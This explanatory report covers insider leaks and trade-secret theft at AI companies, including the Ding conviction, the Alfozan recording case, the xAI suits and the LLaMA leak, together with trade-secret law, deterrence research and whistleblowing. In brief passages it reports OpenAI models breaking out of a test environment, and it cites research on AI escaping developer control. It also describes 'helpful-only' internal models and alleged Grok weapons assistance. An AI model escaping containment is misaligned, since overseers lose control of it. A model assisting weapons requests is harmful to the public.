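# Leaks and trade-secret thefts by insiders at AI companies: how far vetting and accountability hold

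## What AI companies entrust to their staff, and the cases on record

An insider at an AI company is anyone to whom the company has given access to its premises, systems or secrets. Most insiders are employees, but the term also covers contractors and approved outsiders, such as a university researcher with permission to download a model that is not public. The largest developers employ thousands of people, many of whom handle material that a rival firm or a foreign intelligence service would pay for. A company cannot lock all of this material away from the people who build it, so it relies partly on choosing them well and partly on the prospect of punishment for anyone who abuses the access.

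### What an insider can take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the data, engineers or months of computing used to make it. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A competitor could study the stolen model closely or train its own model on the answers, but would risk discovery if it sold the copy openly. A state has less to fear from discovery. It could run the model for hacking or intelligence work on its own servers, where the developer could neither see the use nor stop it, and could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Either thief would still need many advanced chips to run a model of that size, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

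Source code here means the programs that prepare the data, run the training and serve the finished model to customers. It does not contain the model, so a thief who has only the code must still pay for training. A rival would save engineering time, perhaps a great deal, since keeping thousands of chips at work on one job is difficult. A hostile state might be more interested in finding security flaws in the code and using them to break in later.

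Training methods include which data a laboratory uses and in what proportions, which settings it chooses, and which experiments failed. A rival that learned them could reach the same ability with less computing and avoid repeating the failed experiments. This advantage fades as other researchers find the same methods. The knowledge is unusually easy to take, because much of it fits in a few pages or in an engineer's memory and can be passed on in conversation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of seeking knowledge of this kind from one of xAI's engineers during recruitment. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in June 2026.

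The one case here that has ended in a conviction involved designs for chips and data centres. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a Justice Department press release of January 2026, describes the files Linwei Ding took from Google, which covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, the software through which the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Such designs are more attractive to Chinese companies and the Chinese state because US export controls restrict their purchases of the best American chips. A buyer would still need a factory able to produce the chips, so the software, which needs no factory, may be some of the most useful material.

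Business plans include release dates, prices, planned acquisitions, negotiations with governments and the company's own security arrangements. A competitor who knew them could time its own launch or outbid the company for a supplier. A state could learn what the company intends to tell regulators, or where its security is weak. People discuss these plans aloud, so a thief can get them without access to a computer system. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that an engineer hid a recorder in a conference room that executives used.

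### Vetting, detection and accountability

Trust in staff rests on three things, and each can fail while the other two work.

Vetting means the checks a company makes on a person before granting access and repeats while the access lasts. For employees, they may cover identity, work history, criminal record and outside business interests. Checks on outside recipients are likely to be thinner, perhaps covering only the applicant's institution and the stated purpose of the request. Either kind of check can find only what already exists. A person may join with a clean record and honest intentions and change course years later, over money, a grievance, an offer from abroad or pressure on relatives. According to *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, a February 2025 Justice Department press release on the charges against Ding, Google hired him in 2019 and the copying began around May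 2022. If he formed the plan only then, even a flawless check at hiring would have missed it. Repeated checks narrow the gap if staff report their outside ties or the company can learn of them another way, but Ding kept his links to two Chinese technology companies secret. When vetting fails, the company may still notice the theft, and a court may still punish it.

A company may learn of a breach through monitoring, a colleague or chance. Detection is hard because insiders are allowed to do most of what a thief would do, such as opening files, copying them between machines and discussing them with colleagues. A theft that resembles ordinary work may go unnoticed for months, or forever. Careful hiring and severe penalties do nothing about such a theft, even if they prevent others. A company that discovers a week late that its weights were copied may identify the thief but still be unable to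 get the secret back, because nobody can be sure how many more copies exist.

Accountability means the consequences an insider can expect for a breach, which are dismissal, a civil suit or prosecution. It works mainly by deterring breaches. It can fail even when a company picks its people well and notices a leak within hours. If hundreds of people had the same file, the company may be unable to tell who leaked it. A suspect may have left for a country that does not extradite to the United States. Some companies will prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial that would expose their secrets, and some penalties are small compared with the reward for the breach. Penalties also do little to deter people who act from conviction or under threat.

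Accountability, unlike vetting, depends on detection, because a breach must be noticed before anyone can be punished for it. If an insider simply weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty, a one-in-ten chance of a penalty deters no better than a certain penalty a tenth the size. Long maximum sentences may therefore do little to deter insiders at a company that rarely catches anyone.

Companies also have technical protections, such as systems that let staff run a model but prevent any one person from copying its weights. These reduce how much a company has to trust its staff, which is a separate matter from how reliably staff honor that trust.

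### What the law forbids

Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), an online copy of the federal statutes, sets out two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value of its own because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Marking a document confidential is therefore not enough to make it a trade secret. The definition covers information in any form, so a photograph of a screen can hold a trade secret as well as a file can.

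A defendant can contest either condition. When the Google trial opened, Ding's lawyer argued that the copied documents did not meet the legal definition and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law. "You can be a bad employee," the lawyer told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted Ding, but much conduct that breaks a company's rules is not a crime.

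Trade-secret law also protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A firm that let anybody copy its weights would struggle to show that it had done so, so a company that vets its staff carelessly can lose its legal claim along with the secret. Publication can do more damage, because once information has spread widely online, a court may find that it is now generally known. The owner then has little beyond a claim against the person who leaked it.

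Misappropriation is the civil wrong of improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Owners used to bring such claims mainly under state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which the Senate passed by 87 votes to none, added a federal claim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2016), the Act's supporters wanted companies to be able to win both money and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The company brings the suit itself and has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

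Civil liability extends beyond the person who took the secret to anyone who acquires it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through improper means. A company can sue a former engineer's new employer on this basis, but hiring the engineer is not enough to make the new employer liable. The Act also forbids courts to bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions a court puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

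The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Only the government can prosecute them, and it must prove them beyond a reasonable doubt.

Section 1832 of the federal criminal code defines theft of trade secrets as taking a secret for the economic benefit of the thief or anyone else but the owner, while knowing or intending that the owner will be harmed. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a condition that a commercial AI system easily meets. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine on each count.

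Economic espionage, under section 1831, means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) points out that section 1832 requires the thief to be aware of the injury to the owner, whereas section 1831 requires only intent or knowledge of the foreign benefit. A person who stole for a foreign state with no thought of harming the company could therefore commit the more serious crime without meeting that requirement of section 1832.

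Prosecutors may also find the foreign beneficiary hardest to prove, since ties to companies in China are not by themselves ties to the state. In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. On August 20 the trial judge threw out all the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives the reason: the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

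Prosecutors can sometimes charge insiders without using trade-secret law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement, reports that the OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. That offence does not depend on whether anyone in the room mentioned a trade secret.

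### The main cases

The weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023, appeared on a public forum about a week later, and it is still not known who posted them. Meta had chosen a gated release, giving the weights only to applicants it approved, many of them researchers outside the company. The leak is therefore relevant to how well a developer can vet not only its employees but also outside recipients, whom it does not supervise and cannot dismiss.

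The thefts from Google have been proved beyond reasonable doubt, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The punishment so far has been much lower than the maximum. Miller (2026) reports a prison term of one year minus a day in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The claims against Alfozan are still only allegations. Prosecutors have added to them since the arrest in October 2026. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors now say Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential ones. The judge who granted bail in November doubted the alleged Saudi connection, saying that the government had no "spy story", according to The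 Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. No court has upheld xAI's claims either. The table lists xAI's suits against OpenAI and against the engineer Xuechen Li separately because they have proceeded differently.

| Year | Company | Person's relation to it | What left, or allegedly left | Proved or alleged | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta | Unknown; approved outsiders held the weights | LLaMA model weights | Leak undisputed, leaker unknown | No publicly known charge or suit |
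| 2022–23 | Google | Linwei Ding, software engineer | Designs and software for AI chips and supercomputers | Theft proved; espionage not proved | Prison term of a year minus a day, per Miller; appeal under way, per MLex |
| 2025 | xAI | Xuechen Li, senior engineer, since departed | Confidential information about the Grok chatbot | Alleged; Li denies wrongdoing | Separate suit by xAI still open in June 2026, per Claims Journal |
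| 2025 | xAI | OpenAI, a rival that was recruiting Li | The same information, through Li | Alleged; the court found that xAI had not shown it | Dismissed in June 2026 with no right to refile, per Claims Journal |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Abdulrahman Alfozan, engineer since July 2025 | Recordings of executives' meetings; files and photographs | Alleged | Awaiting trial; $1 million bail in November 2026, per The Jerusalem Post |

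## Whether staff can be trusted: the argument for and the argument against

AI companies let staff do things with a model that they would not let customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own research. Staff may also be able to change a model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's code or have it start a training run. A company that allows this is trusting the same people it lets read its source code, and for much the same reasons, so an argument for trusting staff with powerful systems is largely an argument for trusting them with secrets as well.

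### The argument for trust

No company or researcher appears to have published the argument in full. The version here is a reconstruction from remarks in print and from companies' practice:

1. A company's staff are few, and the company knows who they are.
2. The company screens them before giving them access.
3. It logs what they do on its systems, so it can trace a breach to a person.
4. They have careers and company shares to lose.
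5. The law can reach them.

On this view, giving staff powerful systems adds little risk compared with giving them to the public. A customer can open an account under a false name, from a country that does not cooperate with American courts, and may have nothing to lose except the account. A staff engineer works under a real name and may hold shares worth more than a rival would pay for a stolen file. Screening is meant to keep out people who are dishonest when they apply, and the last three premises are about people who join in good faith and are tempted later.

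Kwon and Casper come closest to stating the argument for trusting staff. Inside a company, they write, "users are employees rather than anonymous actors", and the company controls the environment, so it can accept the risks of weaker safeguards in return for better performance. They are explaining what companies do, not defending it, and they also warn that an employee with the right permissions could cause harm with an internal system, either deliberately or through badly designed instructions.

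OpenAI may similarly assume that misuse comes mainly from outsiders. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sorts the company's safeguards by stage. The heading for internal deployment is about testing a model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) and closely monitoring its behaviour. Misuse comes up in the heading for external deployment. This arrangement is weak evidence of the assumption, since anyone monitoring a model closely would also see some of what staff ask it to do.

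*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the internal use of AI, leaves open whether staff can be trusted. It concentrates on two dangers, AI systems that escape their developers' control and companies that gather great power unobserved, and puts misuse outside its scope. But its recommendations do not assume that staff are reliable. It proposes that companies set several levels of access to advanced internal systems and grant them according to need and possibly security clearance.

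Companies' conduct gives some of the premises better support. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports, citing people close to the company, that OpenAI tightened its vetting of staff in 2025. Staff who break the rules also risk their careers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that three people lost their positions after what the company said were violations of its protocols. The law is also enforced. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a recording device in a conference room. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and the publicity it gave the arrest as a sign of how much the government now thinks is at stake.

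The premise about logging is harder to support. Kwon and Casper describe customers as using interfaces that meter and log their access and permit only certain actions, whereas some staff can access a system's configuration. They do not claim that staff activity goes unrecorded, but the contrast suggests that companies may monitor customers more closely than staff. A log also helps only once somebody suspects a theft, because until then the entry looks like any other.

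### The argument for limiting access

After the arrest, security researchers said the alleged recording attempt showed why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

One can accept this without thinking badly of the staff. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 would steal a valuable file within reach in a given year, and that each acts independently. If 3,000 people can open the file, the chance that at least one of them steals it that year is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If only 30 can open it, the chance is about 0.3%. The figures are invented and real employees are not all equally tempted, but the arithmetic shows that "few" in the first premise has to mean few people per secret, not just few employees compared with the public. A short list of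 people with access also makes a leaker easier to identify, which strengthens accountability.

The most detailed complaint that a leading company gave its staff too much access comes from inside OpenAI. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top executives and the board. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

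Much of the complaint was about how OpenAI stored its code. The company kept most of it in a single shared repository, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred a would-be thief, but an AI agent can now search that much material. This complicates the argument for trust, because the powerful systems a company gives its staff can make its secrets easier to find. The five also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and on Slack, a messaging service, where some employees feared a determined person could find crucial information.

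According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of the sources also complained that changes to the internal tools researchers use to test models did not always go through regular security reviews.

OpenAI disputed this account. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as criminals and states. Widmann said its recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo holds only part of its code and no model weights. One of the five sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. The company also said it now reviews the test tools regularly, according to EconoTimes'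 *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The warnings began before ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI's reply is mostly about the present, so the employees may have been right about faults that the company has since partly repaired. OpenAI does not deny having a monorepo but says its most valuable material is not in it. That separation would help protect model weights, but it would do less for training methods, which a reader might work out from ordinary code and research notes. Outsiders cannot check either account. As Radar Digital points out, no one has shown that the practices the sources criticised led to the recording-device case, and a person can hide a recorder in a meeting room without having access to the code.

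OpenAI has made changes that partly concede the critics' point. According to Futurism, it has reduced the number of employees with access to sensitive information and limited where they may discuss it, a policy it calls "information tenting". One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 an executive newly in charge of securing internal systems moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure. But Zafar reported in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI had dismissed some of its insider risk team, which is responsible for keeping material such as model weights from leaving the company. OpenAI confirmed changes to the team. Dismissals alone do not show that protection got worse, since a company may be replacing people or reorganising their work.

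Similar complaints and replies have circulated for years. Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets* describes a memo in which a technical program manager told OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired the manager, but said the security concerns were not the reason. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, telling reporters that the company "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI, a firm that looked into AI safety in coordination with the State Department, found minimal security measures among AI professionals and heard of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

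Competition may explain why managers would pass over such warnings. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that it is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Limits on access take engineers' time to build and slow down people who need something from another team. Reuters' sources thought that such limits might also complicate the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were then planning, and Reuters noted that comparatively open research practices help the companies recruit people and encourage creative work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes a separate episode that fits DePue's explanation. It reports that two employees warned executives about the security of model tests months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and that the executives replied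 that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. That warning was about containing models, so it is evidence of how managers treated a warning that threatened a deadline, but offers little evidence about theft by staff.

Broad access is also dangerous when every employee is honest, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account can reach whatever that employee can. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, got from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum to its monorepo through staff accounts in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had got in, and stopped without reading the source code. No amount of screening would have helped, nor would the threat of dismissal or prosecution, because the employees had done nothing to be punished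 for. Separate repositories would have contained the damage better, since a monorepo does not isolate one project from another.

### Why detection matters more than the sentence

Both arguments depend on assumptions about what deters people. Those who trust staff point out that insiders who leak or steal risk their careers, shares and freedom. Critics can answer that insiders risk none of these unless somebody notices the breach. Criminologists have studied deterrence for decades, though mostly for ordinary crime.

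The criminologist Daniel Nagin writes in *Deterrence* that considerable evidence supports the conventional belief that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity. If people simply weighed the expected penalty against the gain, doubling the chance of punishment would have exactly the same effect as doubling the sentence. Nagin adds that what matters is the certainty of getting caught, whatever the courts do afterwards. His conclusion rests on a review of scholarship since the 1960s and of five leading studies from the past two decades, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) puts it more strongly, calling the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

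Raising the chance of detection may deter an employee more than lengthening the sentence, because much of the loss comes from discovery itself. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *L* the value of the job, shares and reputation lost as soon as the company finds out, *c* the chance that a prosecution then succeeds, and *S* the amount the person would pay to avoid the sentence. The expected loss is *p* × (*L* + *c* × *S*). Suppose that an engineer has $3 million to lose at the company and would pay $4 million to avoid prison, that one prosecution in four succeeds, and that the chance of detection is 10%. The expected loss is $400,000, so an offer of $600,000 for the company's secrets would tempt anyone who thought only of money. If Congress doubled the sentence, and the engineer would then pay twice as much to avoid it, the expected loss would rise to $500,000, still less than the offer. If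 the company instead doubled the chance of detection, the expected loss would be $800,000, which is more than the offer.

The same formula shows that the premise about careers and shares may be weakest for the people a company has most reason to worry about. *L* is large for an engineer who means to stay, but much smaller for one who has already accepted a job elsewhere and can sell any shares. An approved outsider has no job at the company to lose. If *L* is zero, the expected loss in the example falls to $100,000.

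Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes two of Nagin's findings from a 2013 essay, and they have opposite implications for deterring theft by staff. The first is that people who have never broken the law, or have only just begun to, rate the risk of capture higher than experienced offenders do. Most employees tempted to steal would be doing it for the first time, so they may overestimate the risk, which helps the company. The second is that people who get away with an offence lower their estimate of the risk. If an engineer copies one file and the company misses it, that may encourage the engineer to copy another.

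Deterrence depends on how likely employees think they are to be caught. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review by a social psychologist at Yale, also finds this perceived certainty to be the most important factor. A company could in principle raise it without catching anyone, by telling staff what it monitors, and a well-publicised arrest may also raise it. Tyler is less favourable to deterrence than Nagin, describing it as "a costly mechanism to achieve minor gains in compliance" and reporting that other approaches work as well or better at lower cost. Tyler's best-known work is on people who obey rules because they regard those in charge as legitimate. If that holds inside AI companies, staff whose security warnings go unanswered may become less inclined to follow the company's rules, though nobody seems to have tested this.

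It is uncertain how far any of these findings apply to trade-secret theft. Even for ordinary crime, the National Institute of Justice quotes Nagin as finding that deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large". A well-paid engineer who plans a theft over several weeks probably weighs the consequences more carefully than someone who starts a bar fight, and has more to lose. But a foreign state can weaken the deterrent by offering money and a safe place to live.

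### The questions in dispute

The two sides first disagree about whether screening selects reliable people. Thieves are rare, which makes them hard to pick out. If five of 5,000 applicants would steal, a check that identified four of them but wrongly flagged one honest applicant in twenty would flag about 254 people, 250 of them honest. A company that rejected everyone flagged would lose a great deal of talent, and one that hired most of them would probably let in some of the four thieves. People who work in personnel security do not claim to have solved this. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, treats the risks from trusted humans as hard to understand and manage. The case for trust would be stronger if known thieves turned out to have joined companies that barely checked them, or to have had records that an ordinary check would have exposed. It would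 be weaker if thieves had passed thorough checks, or had decided to steal years after being hired.

The case for trusting staff also depends on whether companies notice breaches in time. How much time they have depends on what is taken. A company that learns within a week that an engineer has been photographing a product plan may still be able to change the plan, but it cannot recall model weights that someone has posted online. The useful facts about each breach are the delay between the first act and its discovery, whether the material had left by then, and how the company found out. Monitoring that raised an alarm before anything got out would be good evidence for trust, while discovery by luck, or by a stranger who came across the material online, would be evidence for limiting access. Companies could also test their ability to detect theft by having a trusted employee try to remove a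 worthless file marked as secret, and recording how often and how quickly anyone noticed. Publishing the results would give outsiders better evidence than company assurances do.

Judging whether punishment reaches the people responsible partly requires counting how many of the breaches companies discover are traced to a person, and recording what happens next. If dismissal nearly always follows, and prosecution follows in serious cases, the premises about careers and the law look sound even where sentences are short, given what Nagin found about severity. Unidentified leakers, suspects who leave the country and companies that prefer to keep quiet are a much bigger problem for those premises than short sentences. A rival that benefits from the stolen material without penalty would also weaken them, because it would still have a reason to make the next offer.

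The hardest disagreement is about whether the known cases represent the unknown ones. Everyone argues from breaches that were noticed and made public, and these may be the clumsy ones. A company may also know of a theft and not disclose it. According to Newser, OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 that a hacker had stolen information from it, but did not tell the public or federal law enforcement. The company believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The theft became public only in 2024. That hacker was an outsider, but a company has at least as much reason to keep quiet about a theft by an employee.

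Better reporting could narrow this disagreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish summaries about the models they use internally and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. No standard procedure for such reports exists yet. California now requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either law. If auditors with full access looked for hidden thefts at several companies and found almost none, the case for trust would be much stronger. It would be much weaker if stolen code or weights kept turning up at rivals or abroad and their owners had not noticed the thefts.

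## The argument that many cases concern job changes or public-interest disclosure

People who trust staff and people who want to restrict them both argue from the record of breaches. Others argue that this record is misleading because companies wrongly treat many job changes and public-interest disclosures as betrayal. An engineer who leaves for a rival takes skills that no employer owns. A researcher who warns outsiders about a dangerous product may break a confidentiality agreement but serves the public. Neither case is evidence of poor vetting. Punishing these people could even do harm, since engineers would be stuck with their employers and the public would learn of dangers later, perhaps only after an accident.

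How common such cases are depends on how they are counted. In two episodes in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Meta dismissed about 22 people for alleged leaks, while the main cases of theft or alleged theft and secret recording involve three named engineers, Ding, Li and Alfozan. Neither list is complete, so the ratio means little. But counting all of them as "insider threats" would group very different cases together.

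### Changing jobs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which workers promise not to join a rival for some time after leaving a job. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow restraints. Since January 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states, and a worker can sue an employer who tries to enforce one. Britain restricts non-competes less, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing researchers there from joining rivals for up to a year while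 still paying them.

California's rule against non-competes has a public purpose. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it let engineers change jobs and spread ideas between firms, which helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms around Boston, where employers could enforce non-competes. If Gilson is right, some of what an AI company sees as leakage is the same spread of ideas that helped create the industry.

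An employer without a non-compete might try to get the same result through trade-secret law by arguing that the new job is so similar to the old one that the engineer will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. A federal appeals court accepted the doctrine in 1995, when it upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker Oats for several months. California's Court of Appeal rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which involved a sales executive who had moved to a rival lock maker. The court reasoned that the doctrine would impose a non-compete after the fact on someone who had never agreed to one. In California, the old employer therefore has to show that the engineer has misused a secret or is threatening to.

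Departing employees still may not use or pass on the secret itself, but it is difficult to tell apart from skill. Suppose an engineer spends three years at Laboratory A keeping large training runs from failing, then joins Laboratory B and takes no files. In the first week, a training run at B becomes unstable. The engineer recognises the pattern, reduces the size of the model's adjustments at each step, and restarts from an earlier saved copy. Published papers describe both remedies, and knowing from experience when to use them is general skill, even though A paid for that experience.

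A month later, B is choosing its training data. The engineer remembers the best proportions of code, books and web pages, which A found by running 200 experiments costing $100,000 each, and writes them on a whiteboard. If A had kept the proportions within a small team and no rival knew them, they are probably a trade secret, and B has just received the result of $20 million of work. Saying that the numbers came from memory would not help the engineer. An intermediate case is harder to judge: B proposes an experiment that failed at A, and the engineer says only that it is unlikely to be worth the time. A could claim that the failure is itself a valuable secret, but a court that forbade the remark would come close to forbidding the engineer to do the new job well.

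Such borderline knowledge moves between AI companies all the time. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), a lawsuit by the former xAI engineer Devin Kim, describes some of it. According to the complaint, Kim recruited a group of former colleagues to build xAI's chatbot website, and engineers who came from Google, Meta and OpenAI said xAI's internal research tools compared well with those at their old employers. They had to remember how the old tools worked to make that comparison, but nobody appears to have accused them of theft.

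The argument from job changes is therefore strong for engineers who take only their skills with them. It is no defence for an engineer who copies files before leaving, because a new job does not explain the copying. xAI accuses Xuechen Li of taking confidential information in this way, which Li denies.

### Dismissals over leaks at OpenAI and Meta

The best-known dispute over a leak at an AI company is about a document on safety. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. It was not clear what either had leaked. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account, but Aschenbrenner gave a long one that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

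Aschenbrenner wrote the memo warning OpenAI's board about theft by foreign states. He told Patel that he first showed it to colleagues and some senior managers, and took it to board members only after a major security incident a few weeks later. OpenAI's personnel department then gave him a formal warning. The alleged leak involved a different document, which he wrote in 2023 to brainstorm the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work. He sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not regard the date as a secret because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for safety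 research.

Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the earlier warning. OpenAI disputes this, according to NDTV. Both sides agree that a document went to outsiders, but they disagree about whether that broke the rules and whether it was the real reason he was fired. Aschenbrenner has an obvious interest in his version, but he also admitted that he had been undiplomatic and that he could not at first remember who had received the document.

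He said he had shared the document openly from his work account, and that OpenAI found it more than six months later, when it searched his records during an investigation. If the document was as sensitive as OpenAI suggested, the company had failed to detect a leak for half a year, though nobody would have had reason to notice a harmless document sooner.

Neither man's career ended. Fortune (2025) reports that Aschenbrenner published a widely read manifesto on AI two months after the firing and later started a hedge fund. Izmailov worked briefly at xAI, then joined Anthropic, and now also teaches at New York University. The case for trusting staff assumes that they have careers to lose, but a dismissal for leaking may do those careers little harm when rivals are short of talent or do not believe the accusation. No prosecution or lawsuit over either man's alleged leak has become public. Aschenbrenner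 did give up shares worth close to a million dollars, by his account, because OpenAI offered them only with a non-disclosure agreement that he refused to sign.

Meta's dismissals fit the public-interest argument less well. In February 2025 the company told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. Journalists had recently published accounts of internal meetings and unannounced products. Meta did not name the employees, and no court case over these leaks seems to have followed. An account of a staff meeting may satisfy readers' curiosity without exposing any danger or wrongdoing, though some of the employees may have thought the public ought to know what Meta's leaders were saying in private. Meta has not published enough about the leaks for outsiders to tell whether they exposed either.

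### The request for a right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. They considered ordinary whistleblower law inadequate because it deals mainly with illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that many of those behind the letter feared retaliation.

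The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or that take away earned pay for it;
2. to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks openly, provided that they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

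Only the letter's last point would excuse releasing confidential material to the public, and then only as a last resort. The letter is therefore a poor defence for someone who goes to a journalist before trying other channels.

No leading company appears to have adopted all four commitments. OpenAI had already said in May 2024, after public criticism, that it would release most former staff from non-disparagement agreements and would not cancel shares they had earned. California has since required the largest developers to provide something close to the anonymous channel.

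### The engineer who says xAI fired him over safety

Devin Kim's case involves no leak. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, allege that from December 2024 he repeatedly told managers that the company was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. He warned that Grok might help users make bombs or biological weapons, and proposed testing it more rigorously and training it to refuse such requests. In August 2025 he sent the company's lawyers a report that Grok treated racial groups differently, and he later described the findings to Elon Musk.

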